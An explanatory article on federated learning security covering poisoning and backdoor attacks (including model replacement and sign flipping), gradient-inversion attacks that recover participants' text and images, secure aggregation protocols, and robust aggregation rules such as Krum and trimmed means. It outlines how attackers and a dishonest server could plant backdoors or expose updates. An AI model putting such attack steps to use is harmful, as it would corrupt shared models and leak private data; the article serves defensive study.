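# Defending federated learning against poisoning through key sharing and participant selection

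## What is poisoning in federated learning, and why are updates hidden from the server?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages, so there is good reason not to copy it all to a data centre. Hospitals also have an interest in learning from each other's records without sharing them, as do banks.

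Federated learning depends on devices sending honest updates. Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through false training data or false updates. A server that could inspect each device's update would have a fair chance of detecting poisoning, but many designs hide the updates from it because they reveal the data behind them.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The devices that could take part are the clients, and those that train in a given round are its participants. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round goes like this:

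1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current model. It leaves most clients out, because beyond a certain number extra participants add little. Phones typically volunteer only while they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data, in small batches, for one or more passes.
3. Each participant uploads the result. The data stay on the device.
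4. The server averages the results, giving each a weight proportional to the number of training examples behind it. The average is the starting model for the next round.

If one phone with 100 examples returns the value 0.2 for some parameter, and another with 300 examples returns 0.6, the new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5.

A model here is a long list of such parameters. A participant's update is the vector of numbers, one per parameter, that it contributes to the model. In the original algorithm, participants upload the whole retrained model rather than the change they made to it, but they all start from the same model, so the server can subtract that model to get the change. Updates are long, since one of the smaller networks in the 2016 experiments, which recognized handwritten digits, had 199,210 parameters, and language models have billions.

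### Kinds of poisoning

McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they did not address. Later work calls such a client a Byzantine participant, meaning one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, whether through malice or a broken device.

An attacker can corrupt the training data or the update itself. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and then lets the device train as usual. The simplest case is label flipping, where the attacker might label pictures of sevens as ones so that the device learns the wrong labels. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because the attacker can submit any update that bad data would have produced, as well as many that it could not. Data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker doesn't have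 to break into the training software.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the route. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes three aims in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs until it is useless.
- Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs.
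- A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger the attacker has picked. The first published example used a small patch added to images; later researchers fooled face recognition with sunglasses and earrings.

Measuring a model's accuracy usually reveals untargeted damage, but it may miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Testing the finished model is therefore a weak defence against backdoors, and the natural place to look for poisoning is in the updates, before the server averages them.

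Averaging offers no protection of its own. Suppose five participants with equal weights train a model that has a single parameter. Four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. If the fifth were honest too, the average would come out at about 1. The attacker would like it to be −10. Five times −10 is −50, and the honest updates add up to 4, so the attacker sends −54:

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.0 − 54) / 5 = −10

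Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement. If the server combines the updates V₁, …, V_N in a weighted sum with non-zero weights λ₁, …, λ_N, a single Byzantine participant can make the result equal any vector U. The proof is the calculation above with letters in place of numbers: the attacker sends

V_N = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λ_{N−1}V_{N−1}) / λ_N

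Their attacker knows everyone else's update, which is a generous assumption. But an attacker without that knowledge can still send −54, which adds −10.8 to the average whatever the others send. Recruiting more honest participants doesn't help much. If 999 of them all send 1, the attacker needs to send −10,999 instead of −54 to pull the average to −10, and averaging doesn't limit the size of an update. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would have to know who the attacker is.

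An attacker can use the same arithmetic to plant a backdoor. When a model has almost finished training, honest updates are small and roughly cancel out. The attacker can then prepare a malicious model, subtract the current shared model from it, and scale up the difference to offset the averaging, so that the new shared model is close to the attacker's. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists this "model replacement" among the main forms of model poisoning.

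A server could reject absurdly large numbers, which would catch −54. But Raj P V and colleagues describe attackers who keep their updates close to honest ones, and some attacks are tailored to a particular defence. To catch anything subtler than an extreme outlier, the server generally has to compare the updates with one another or with a reference.

### Rebuilding training data from an update

A participant computes its update from its data, so the update can reveal information about that data. McMahan and colleagues pointed out the easiest case. If a model's input records only which words a text contains, the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly which words the user has entered.

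A neural network's gradients can also reveal its training data, though less obviously. Suppose every neuron in the first layer receives the whole input. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weights, adds a parameter called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. During training, each example that activates the neuron produces a gradient, which measures how much the error would change with each parameter. For an input x, the gradient of the weights is c·x and the gradient of the bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the first by the second gives x. For example, if the input is the three pixel values (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and c is 0.04, the weight gradients are (0.008, 0.028, 0.020) and the bias gradient is 0.04. Dividing each weight gradient by 0.04 recovers the original pixel values.

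This works only when a single example activates the neuron. When several do, their gradients add up and the ratio is a useless blend. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get around this by recovering every example that is the only one activating some neuron, then subtracting its contribution from all the other neurons. This leaves some of those neurons with only one example, so the process can repeat. An earlier attack of this family recovered about half of a batch of 100 images, even though the attacker controlled the model's parameters. With the new method, a server that only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, with their labels. This result applies when participants send the gradient of a single batch. Several local training steps, as in full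 federated averaging, mix gradients taken at different parameter values, so the ratio no longer gives an example exactly.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (November 2026) recovered text with a weaker attacker, an ordinary participant that sees the shared model before and after the round but never sees anyone else's update. The attacker divides the difference between the two models by the learning rate to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own part to get the average for everybody else. From this it works out which tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred, assembles candidate sentences, computes the gradient each candidate would have caused, and accepts those that fit. It then subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and searches again.

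In one test, four participants trained a small language model on 32 film-review sentences each. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and accepted no false ones. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction found the other 49. Across the experiments, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as there are entries in each of the model's internal vectors. Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences under those conditions.

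The attack becomes less successful as more text goes into the average, and eventually recovers nothing. The full method also needs a model design that GPT-2 doesn't have. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences and got only 38 exactly right. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level the researchers tried, while clipping (capping the size of the gradients) made no difference. However, *TIGER* (2026), which presents a different attack on language models, warns that the apparent failure of existing attacks may understate the real risk.

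The attack should be easier for a curious server, because it receives each update separately and mixing updates makes the text harder to recover. In the smallest setting that Shrikanth and colleagues timed, with 256 tokens combined from four participants, their method recovered 90.6–100% of the sentences in 34 to 69 seconds on one graphics processor. An update from one person's phone may well be based on no more text than that.

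### The conflict between filtering and privacy

The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. In the common version, each pair of participants shares a key and uses it to generate random masks for their updates. The masks cancel when the server adds the updates. Secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the average.

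Secure aggregation also takes away the server's means of catching a poisoner. In the example with five participants, the server learns only that the sum is −50. It may suspect something, but it cannot tell which of the five to drop. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes this conflict between robustness and privacy. The server needs to see individual updates in the clear to remove the outliers, but protecting privacy means masking each update so that it looks like a uniformly random vector. The server then cannot tell an honest 1.0 from a hostile −54.

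Participants could try to avoid this conflict by adding noise to their own updates and then showing them openly, but *Giskard* (2026) notes that impossibility results limit how much privacy, robustness and accuracy such a system can have at once. Cryptography is another option, but most existing protocols compute sums, and a filter needs more than a sum. In September 2026, *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still called it unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods.

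So and colleagues had proposed a protocol designed for the purpose, which they named BREA. In it the server learns how far apart the updates are without learning the updates. Six quantities describe what such a scheme can do:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | participants in the round |
| d | numbers in each update |
| A | largest number of Byzantine participants the scheme tolerates |
| T | largest number of colluding participants it tolerates |
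| D | largest number of dropouts it tolerates |
| m | updates the server keeps and adds up |

Colluding participants pool what they see in order to learn someone else's update, possibly together with the server. They may follow the protocol to the letter while doing so, which is why T is separate from A. A dropout is a participant that falls silent during the round, as phones on poor connections do. BREA's guarantees hold when

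N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

Experiments by So and colleagues used 40 participants, up to 12 of them Byzantine. With 12 Byzantine participants, the formula's 2 × 12 + 1 term takes up 25 of the 40 places and leaves 15. The server can then keep at most 13 updates, and D + 2T, the number of dropouts plus twice the number of colluders, can be at most 15. This allows five dropouts with five colluders, or three dropouts with six.

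### Splitting a secret into shares

BREA and several of its successors rely on a technique from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). It splits a number into pieces, called secret shares, that reveal nothing about the number until enough of them are combined to recover it.

The calculation uses arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Modulo 17, the only numbers are 0 to 16, and counting past 16 returns to 0. So 13 + 12 = 25 becomes 8, the remainder after dividing by 17, and 4 − 13 = −9 also becomes 8. Because 17 is prime, division by any number except 0 also works. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18, which becomes 1.

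Suppose a participant wants to split the secret 5 among three others so that any two of them can recover it. It draws a straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0 and picks the slope at random from 0 to 16. If the slope is 8, the line is 5 + 8x, and the shares are its values modulo 17 at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 4 and 12.

Two points determine a line, so the holders of the shares 13 and 4 can recover the secret together. Working modulo 17, they subtract the first share from the second to get the slope, 4 − 13 = 8, then subtract the slope from the first share to get the secret, 13 − 8 = 5.

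The holder of 13 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 13. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 13; if it were 1, the slope would be 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the holder learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Ordinary numbers would be less safe because, with a positive slope, a share of 13 would show that the secret is below 13.

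To guard against larger groups, the participant replaces the line with a polynomial of degree T whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are all random. Recovering the secret then takes T + 1 shares, and T colluding participants learn nothing about it.

Benaloh (1987), in *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms*, drew attention to a property that makes shares useful for more than storage. If two secrets are split in the same way and each holder adds its two shares, the results are shares of the sum. Let a second participant split the secret 9 with the line 9 + 3x:

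| | Secret | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 5 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Second participant | 9 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| Shares added | 14 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Shares multiplied | 11 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

From the added shares 8 and 2, the slope is 2 − 8 = 11 and the secret is 8 − 11 = 14, which is 5 + 9. Whoever recovers the secret learns the sum but nothing else about the two numbers. To share an update, a participant scales its d entries, rounds them to whole numbers, and shares each one separately. The upper part of the range represents negative values (−3 becomes 14), and the prime must be far larger than 17 so that sums don't wrap around by accident.

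Benaloh designed the scheme for elections. Each voter splits a vote of 0 or 1 into shares for several tellers, each teller adds up the shares it holds, and together they publish the total. A dishonest voter could poison the total by splitting the number 50 instead, so the scheme makes every voter prove that the hidden vote is a 0 or a 1. An update in federated learning has no such short list of valid values. Whether it is suspicious depends on what the other participants sent, so the check has to measure distances between updates, and computing a squared distance requires multiplication as well as addition.

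Shares can also be multiplied, but restoring the result then takes more of them. The product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In the last row of the table, the correct product is 5 × 9 = 45, or 11 modulo 17. A parabola through all three values gives 3 × 3 − 3 × 9 + 12 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17, while a straight line through just 3 and 9 gives 14. Multiplying two sharings of degree T gives one of degree 2T, so restoring the result takes 2T + 1 shares instead of T + 1. This is why each extra colluder takes up two places in the formula for BREA.

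## How do participants use shared keys to hide their updates?

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known secure aggregation protocol, usually called SecAgg. Phones generally can't connect to one another directly, so all their messages pass through the server, the same server their updates must be hidden from. They therefore need a way to agree on secrets even though the server can see the messages they exchange.

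### Agreeing on a key in front of the server

SecAgg uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Everyone, including the server, knows a prime and a base number, here 17 and 3. Each participant picks a secret number, raises the base to that power modulo 17, and publishes the result as its public key:

| | Secret number | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 6 | 3⁶ = 15 |
| Participant 2 | 10 | 3¹⁰ = 8 |
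| Participant 3 | 3 | 3³ = 10 |

To find the key it shares with participant 3, participant 1 raises participant 3's public key, 10, to the power of its own secret, 6. The result is 1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. Participant 3 raises participant 1's public key, 15, to the power of its own secret, 3, and gets 3,375, which also leaves 9. The remainders match because both are equal to the remainder of 3 to the power 6 × 3. In the same way, participants 1 and 2 arrive at 4, and participants 2 and 3 at 2.

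The server has the public keys but none of the secret numbers. It could find a secret number here by trying powers of 3 until one matched a public key, because the prime is only 17. Real systems use groups of numbers so large that no known method could find the secret numbers on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

A dishonest server could hand out its own public keys at this stage, impersonate every other participant to one victim, and remove all the victim's masks. To prevent this, SecAgg requires participants to sign their public keys with an identity they registered beforehand with a trusted third party.

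### Pairwise masks

Each pair now turns its shared key into a mask. For an update with 100,000 entries, both partners feed the key into a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into 100,000 random-looking numbers, so they never have to exchange a message as long as the mask. In the example, each update is a single number, so the shared keys 4, 9 and 2 can serve as masks directly.

One partner adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Here the partner with the lower number adds. If the updates are 3, 5 and 8, the participants compute, modulo 17:

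| | Update | Pairwise masks | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | + 4 + 9 | 16 |
| Participant 2 | 5 | − 4 + 2 | 3 |
| Participant 3 | 8 | − 9 − 2 | 14 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The masked values add up to 33, which is 16 modulo 17, the same as 3 + 5 + 8. The server can learn only this sum from them, because any three updates that add up to 16 could have produced the same masked values with suitable masks.

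### Dropouts and the private mask

The masks cancel only if every participant sends an update. Suppose participant 3 loses its connection before sending anything. The server has 16 and 3, which add up to 2 modulo 17, whereas the two updates add up to 8. The difference comes from the masks 9 and 2 that participants 1 and 2 share with participant 3.

The server could ask the survivors for those masks, but another phone might drop out before answering, and the server would then need that phone's masks too. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having every participant split its secret number into Shamir shares at the start and distribute them to the others. The server relays the shares but can't read them because they are encrypted. In the example, any two shares are enough, so the server can use those from participants 1 and 2 to recover participant 3's secret number, 3. It raises the public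 keys 15 and 8 to the power 3 to get the masks 9 and 2, then subtracts both, which gives 2 − 11 = −9, or 8 modulo 17.

This recovery procedure can expose a participant's update to the server. Suppose participant 3 did send its masked value, 14, but the server says that it didn't. The others release their shares of participant 3's key, and the server uses them to work out the masks, 9 and 2. It then computes 14 + 9 + 2 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17, and 8 is participant 3's update. This can also happen without the server lying, because a slow phone's message may arrive just after the others have released their shares.

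Each participant therefore adds a private mask as well, which it shares with nobody but splits into shares like its secret number. Let the private masks be 7, 1 and 5. The participants now upload 6, 4 and 2. For each participant, the server may ask the others for one of two things:

- If the participant dropped out, they send their shares of its secret number, so that the server can remove the leftover pairwise masks.
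- If it reported, they send their shares of its private mask.

An honest participant never helps the server recover both the private mask and the pairwise masks of the same person. When everyone reports, the server adds the uploads to get 12 and subtracts the private masks, which total 13, to get −1, or 16 modulo 17. If participant 3 drops out, the other two uploads add up to 6 + 4 = 10. The server subtracts the private masks 7 and 1 and the leftover pairwise masks 9 and 2 to get −9, or 8 modulo 17. If the server falsely reports participant 3 missing, it can remove the pairwise masks from that participant's upload of 2 to get 13. But 13 is the update plus a private mask the server doesn't know, so the update could have any value.

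A server could still give participants conflicting reports of who has dropped out. Either partner's secret number is enough to compute a pairwise mask, so the server doesn't need the victim's own key. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could work in a later version of the protocol. The server could claim that all the victim's partners had dropped out and use their keys to rebuild the victim's pairwise masks, while telling the partners that the victim is online and collecting the shares of the victim's private mask. To prevent this, SecAgg has an optional extra round in which participants sign the list of survivors they received and release shares only after seeing enough signatures on the same list.

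### How many colluders it takes

Participants who collude with the server will release both kinds of share and sign any list. If enough of them collude, the private mask no longer helps hide updates. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) works out how many colluding participants the server needs.

Let s be the number of participants in the round (N in the formula for BREA), t the number of shares needed to recover a secret, and x the number of participants the server controls. To expose one victim, the server needs t shares of the victim's secret number and t shares of its private mask. Its x colluders supply x shares of each, so it still needs t − x of each from honest participants. An honest participant supplies only one kind, so the server has to find two separate groups of t − x honest participants, telling one group that the victim dropped out and the other that it didn't. There are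 s − x honest participants, so this works when

2(t − x) ≤ s − x, which means x ≥ 2t − s.

The signed lists don't change this limit, because the server needs t signatures on each of two contradictory lists, and colluders can sign both while honest participants sign only one.

In the example, s is 3 and t is 2, so a single colluder is enough. If participant 1 works for the server, it hands over its shares of both of participant 3's secrets. Participant 2 sends a share of the secret number because it believes that participant 3 has dropped out. Participant 3 sends the share of its private mask that it kept because it believes that nothing is wrong. The server then has two shares of each secret.

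A higher threshold gives more protection against collusion, but the round fails if fewer than t participants remain to supply shares. With 100 participants:

| Shares needed (t) | Dropouts the round survives | Colluders needed to break privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 2 |
| 67 | 33 | 34 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 |

Raising t by one reduces the number of dropouts SecAgg can tolerate by one and increases the number of colluders the server needs by two. In BREA's notation, SecAgg needs N ≥ 2D + T + 1. If the server may collude with participants, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend the smallest t above two thirds of the participants (the middle row). A server that controls 33 of the 100 participants then learns only sums that include at least 34 honest updates.

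These limits apply to the participants in a single round, who may be a few hundred out of a very large population. A server that can choose the participants may be able to fill the round with its own colluders.

### SecAgg+ and sparse masking

In SecAgg, every participant shares a mask with every other, so 1,000 participants have 499,500 masks in total. Dropouts take especially long to handle, because the server has to regenerate the mask between each missing participant and each remaining one. If 300 of the 1,000 drop out, the server has to regenerate 300 × 700 = 210,000 masks, each as long as an update. In 2017, the server's work on updates of 100,000 entries took a single processor thread 5 seconds when nobody dropped out and almost 7 minutes when 30% did.

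*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced SecAgg+, a protocol that uses fewer masks than SecAgg. Each participant exchanges masks and secret shares with only k others, called its neighbours, and k grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. The masks still cancel in the sum because one neighbour adds each mask and the other subtracts it. If everyone is everyone else's neighbour, SecAgg+ is the same as SecAgg.

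The choice of neighbours affects how well the masks hide updates. If the participants fell into two groups with no masks between them, the masks would cancel within each group and the server would learn two sums instead of one. If all of a participant's neighbours colluded with the server, none of that participant's pairwise masks would remain secret. SecAgg+ therefore picks neighbours at random. *FED-χ²* (2021) describes one way to do this, which starts from a fixed pattern where everyone has k neighbours and randomly assigns participants to places in it.

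Choosing neighbours at random makes bad neighbourhoods very unlikely. Bell and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 participants, of whom up to 5% are corrupt and up to 5% drop out, each needs to communicate with only 3% of the others, or about 300 neighbours. This reduces the total number of masks from 50 million to 1.5 million. Each participant can then be confident that the server sees its update only in a sum with at least 5,000 others.

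The collusion limit now applies within each neighbourhood, because only neighbours hold a participant's shares. If t of the k shares recover a secret, 2t − k colluding neighbours can expose it. This gives a dishonest server a reason to influence who neighbours whom, and Zhao, Wan and Guan criticize SecAgg+ in *ClusterGuard* for overlooking the possibility that the server and participants rig the graph together. The stronger version of SecAgg+, meant for dishonest servers, also doesn't guarantee that the server learns only a single total. Ma and colleagues point out that with 5,000 participants, 20% of them corrupt and another 20% dropping out, the server could learn separate sums for two subsets.

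SecAgg+ is still in use. The open-source framework Flower includes an implementation, documented in its *secaggplus workflow*. Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built on the same design in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, training a model on recordings of brain activity with up to 70 simulated hospitals.

### Fewer messages and fewer masks

SecAgg and SecAgg+ each compute a single sum, but training takes hundreds or thousands of sums. Participants can't reuse their keys from one round to the next. If participant 3 drops out in one round, the server learns its secret number and therefore all its pairwise masks. If it then rejoined with the same secret number and stayed online, the protocol would also let the server recover participant 3's private mask, and the server could read the update.

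Flamingo, a system by Ma and colleagues, combines each long-term shared key with the round number to produce a fresh mask for every round. Participants encrypt the keys to these masks so that the server can unlock them only with the help of a small, randomly chosen committee. This lets the server handle a participant dropping out without learning any long-term key. Training a network to recognize handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with Flamingo and roughly three and a half hours with SecAgg+.

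Pairwise masks also make some waiting unavoidable, because a phone can't mask its update before it knows its neighbours. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that become available at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes more than 15 minutes, and the earliest may have gone by then. In Willow, each phone instead encrypts its update under its own key and sends a single message whenever it is ready. The server can add up the encrypted updates, and a committee then helps it obtain a key that decrypts only the total.

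According to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), Google has since built a system that needs only one message per device and also runs the server's part inside protected hardware. The company had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because devices had to stay online through several rounds. The announced application of the new system is measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work, which involves collecting statistics, not training a model.

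In Willow, the committee's total work in checking for a dishonest server grows in proportion to the number of phones. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) cut this to logarithmic growth in *WillowFold*, so checking a sum over 8 million phones takes less than a second. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) drops masks and returns to Benaloh's idea of adding up shares, with a small committee of participants acting as the tellers. For 100,000 participants with updates of 100,000 entries, it is 4.6 times as fast as OPA, an earlier protocol in which each participant sends one message. But DisAgg assumes that the server follows the protocol, and it gives committee members more data to handle.

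In all these designs, participants must trust a committee much smaller than the full set of participants in the round. Willow needs more than half of its committee to be honest. In Flamingo, corrupt members and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the committee.

### Poisoned updates behind the masks

None of these protocols checks whether an update is honest. Suppose participant 3 reverses its update and enters −8 instead of 8. Leaving the private masks aside, it uploads −8 − 9 − 2 = −19, or 15, instead of the honest value of 14. The masks still cancel, and the sum is 0 instead of 16.

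Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the server can repeat the round with different participants when the result is obviously malformed. That works only if the damage is visible, and a participant that merely doubles its values would be hard to notice. Masking may even make the attacker's job easier, because a poisoner no longer has to keep its update inconspicuous. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the attacker can submit any parameters it likes when updates are masked.

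Newer systems often have the same gap. Rajabi and Toorani exclude poisoning and backdoors from the threats their hospital system covers. The system does limit the size of each update, which would weaken crude attacks, but each hospital applies the limit itself before masking, and the server has no way to check that it did.

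## How does the server choose which updates to keep?

A server can look for poisoned updates by comparing the updates it receives. If most participants are honest and have similar data, their updates should be close together, so an update far from the rest is suspicious. Researchers first developed rules based on this idea for servers that can read each update.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues, who proved that a single attacker can control an average, proposed a rule called Krum in the same paper. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server has to decide in advance how many Byzantine participants, A, it wants to tolerate. It then does the following:

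1. It computes the squared distance between every two updates, by subtracting one from the other entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up.
2. For each update, it finds the N − A − 2 other updates nearest to it. The sum of the squared distances to these neighbours is the update's score.
3. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose five participants send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 10, and the server allows for one Byzantine participant. Each update then has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours:

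| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 73.96 + 79.21 | 153.17 |

Krum picks 1.0. The plain mean is 2.86, about twice the largest honest value.

Two colluding attackers can beat a rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while one attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5. The mean of all seven values is 17.5, and the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points, so the server would choose the second attacker's update. Krum with A = 2 counts only the three nearest neighbours, which gives 17.5 a score of about 807, while no honest update scores more than 0.14.

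### Keeping more than one update

Krum keeps only one participant's update, while Multi-Krum keeps m updates and averages them. In Blanchard and colleagues' definition of Multi-Krum, the server picks an update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has m of them. This works as long as N − m > 2A + 2. The m + 2 term in the formula for BREA, the private scheme by So and colleagues, expresses the same condition.

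The server can also compute the scores once and average the m updates with the lowest scores, which is what "multi-Krum" usually means today. In the first example, with m = 3, it would keep 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 and return about 0.97. With m = 4, it would return 1.075, the mean of the four honest values. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this shortcut but did not prove its resilience.

Practitioners mostly prefer multi-Krum to Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several published experiments in which multi-Krum was more robust and made training faster. Flower includes a ready-made implementation (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

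### What the guarantee requires

Krum can pick a Byzantine update, but any update it picks is guaranteed, on average, to move the model in roughly the right direction.

An honest update has N − A − 2 neighbours, but there are at least N − A − 1 other honest updates, so at least one of them is not a neighbour. Every neighbour, Byzantine or not, is at least as close as that update. Attackers therefore can't push an honest update's score above a limit set by the distances between honest updates. To be selected, a Byzantine update needs a score at least as low as any honest update's. If N > 2A + 2, it has more neighbours than there are Byzantine participants, so at least one neighbour is honest and the selected update must lie fairly close to it.

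Blanchard and colleagues call the resulting property (α, A)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, which is what an honest participant would compute on average, and let F be the update the server ends up using. The main condition is

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

where E F is the average of F over the random choice of training examples, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and α is an angle below 90 degrees. The inner product on the left is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. A second, more technical condition stops F from fluctuating much more wildly than honest updates do.

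Krum has this property if N > 2A + 2, the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean g, and

η(N, A) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here σ is the typical error in one entry of an honest update, so √d · σ is the typical length of the error in the whole update. The factor η depends only on the number of participants:

η(N, A) = √( 2 · ( N − A + (A(N − A − 2) + A²(N − A − 1)) / (N − 2A − 2) ) )

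Dividing the left side of the inequality by ‖g‖ gives sin α. If sin α is one half, the average chosen update points within 30 degrees of the true gradient.

This requirement is hard for honest participants to meet. With 40 participants, η is about 9 if one of them is Byzantine and about 26 if 12 are. In the second case, the true gradient has to be about 26 times as long as the typical error.

This condition is harder to meet in large models. If σ is 0.001, the typical error in a model with 100 parameters has length 0.01, and the gradient has to be longer than about 0.26. In the digit-recognizing network with 199,210 parameters, the error has length 0.45, and the gradient has to be longer than 11.4. The gradient may grow with the model too, but every extra parameter adds noise even if it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Participants can reduce the noise by using more examples per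 update, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so offsetting a hundredfold increase in d requires batches a hundred times as large.

The condition also fails towards the end of training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training reaches a region where the error is "almost flat". Attackers can exploit the noise in that region to bias the server's choice.

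Bareilles and colleagues analyse the shortcut version of multi-Krum without assuming anything about how honest updates are distributed. They ask how far the output can lie from the mean of the honest updates in the worst case, compared with how widely the honest updates are scattered. Their coefficient κ is the largest possible value of

(squared distance from the output to the honest mean) / (variance of the honest updates)

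For 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas give these limits:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |

Multi-Krum's output is never further from the honest mean than about 1.6 (the square root of 2.6) times the typical distance of an honest update. Krum's guaranteed limit is 2.6 times that distance. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that multi-Krum is better, but they fit the experiments. Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property. Both analyses count one more neighbour than the original rule, which lets multi-Krum tolerate any A below N/2.

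A small κ helps little when honest updates vary widely. Their variance adds up over all d entries and also grows when participants have different kinds of data, as phone users do.

### Medians, trimmed means, Bulyan and FoolsGold

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the N values that participants sent for each parameter. In the example with five values, the result is 1.1. As long as most values for a parameter are honest, the median lies between two honest values, and the server doesn't need to know A. The resulting vector may be one that nobody sent, which can be an advantage. Suppose three participants send (99, 1, 1), (1, 99, 1) and (1, 1, 99), each with one corrupted entry. The median is (1, 1, 1), but a rule that returns one of the received updates has to return a vector containing a 99. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that all such rules, including Krum,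 fail when corruption is spread across participants in this way.

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry, but discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Trimming one value from each end of the example leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.17. The share trimmed from each end must be at least A/N, so the server needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared the two rules. If each participant has n examples, the error of the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to (A/N)/√n + 1/√(nN), which is the best any rule can do for a well-behaved class of problems. The median has an additional error of 1/n, which matters when participants have little data. However, the proof for the trimmed mean requires extreme gradient values to be rarer than the proof for the median does. In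 an early test with 40 machines training a simple digit classifier, two machines swapped their labels (0 for 9, 1 for 8 and so on). Accuracy with plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

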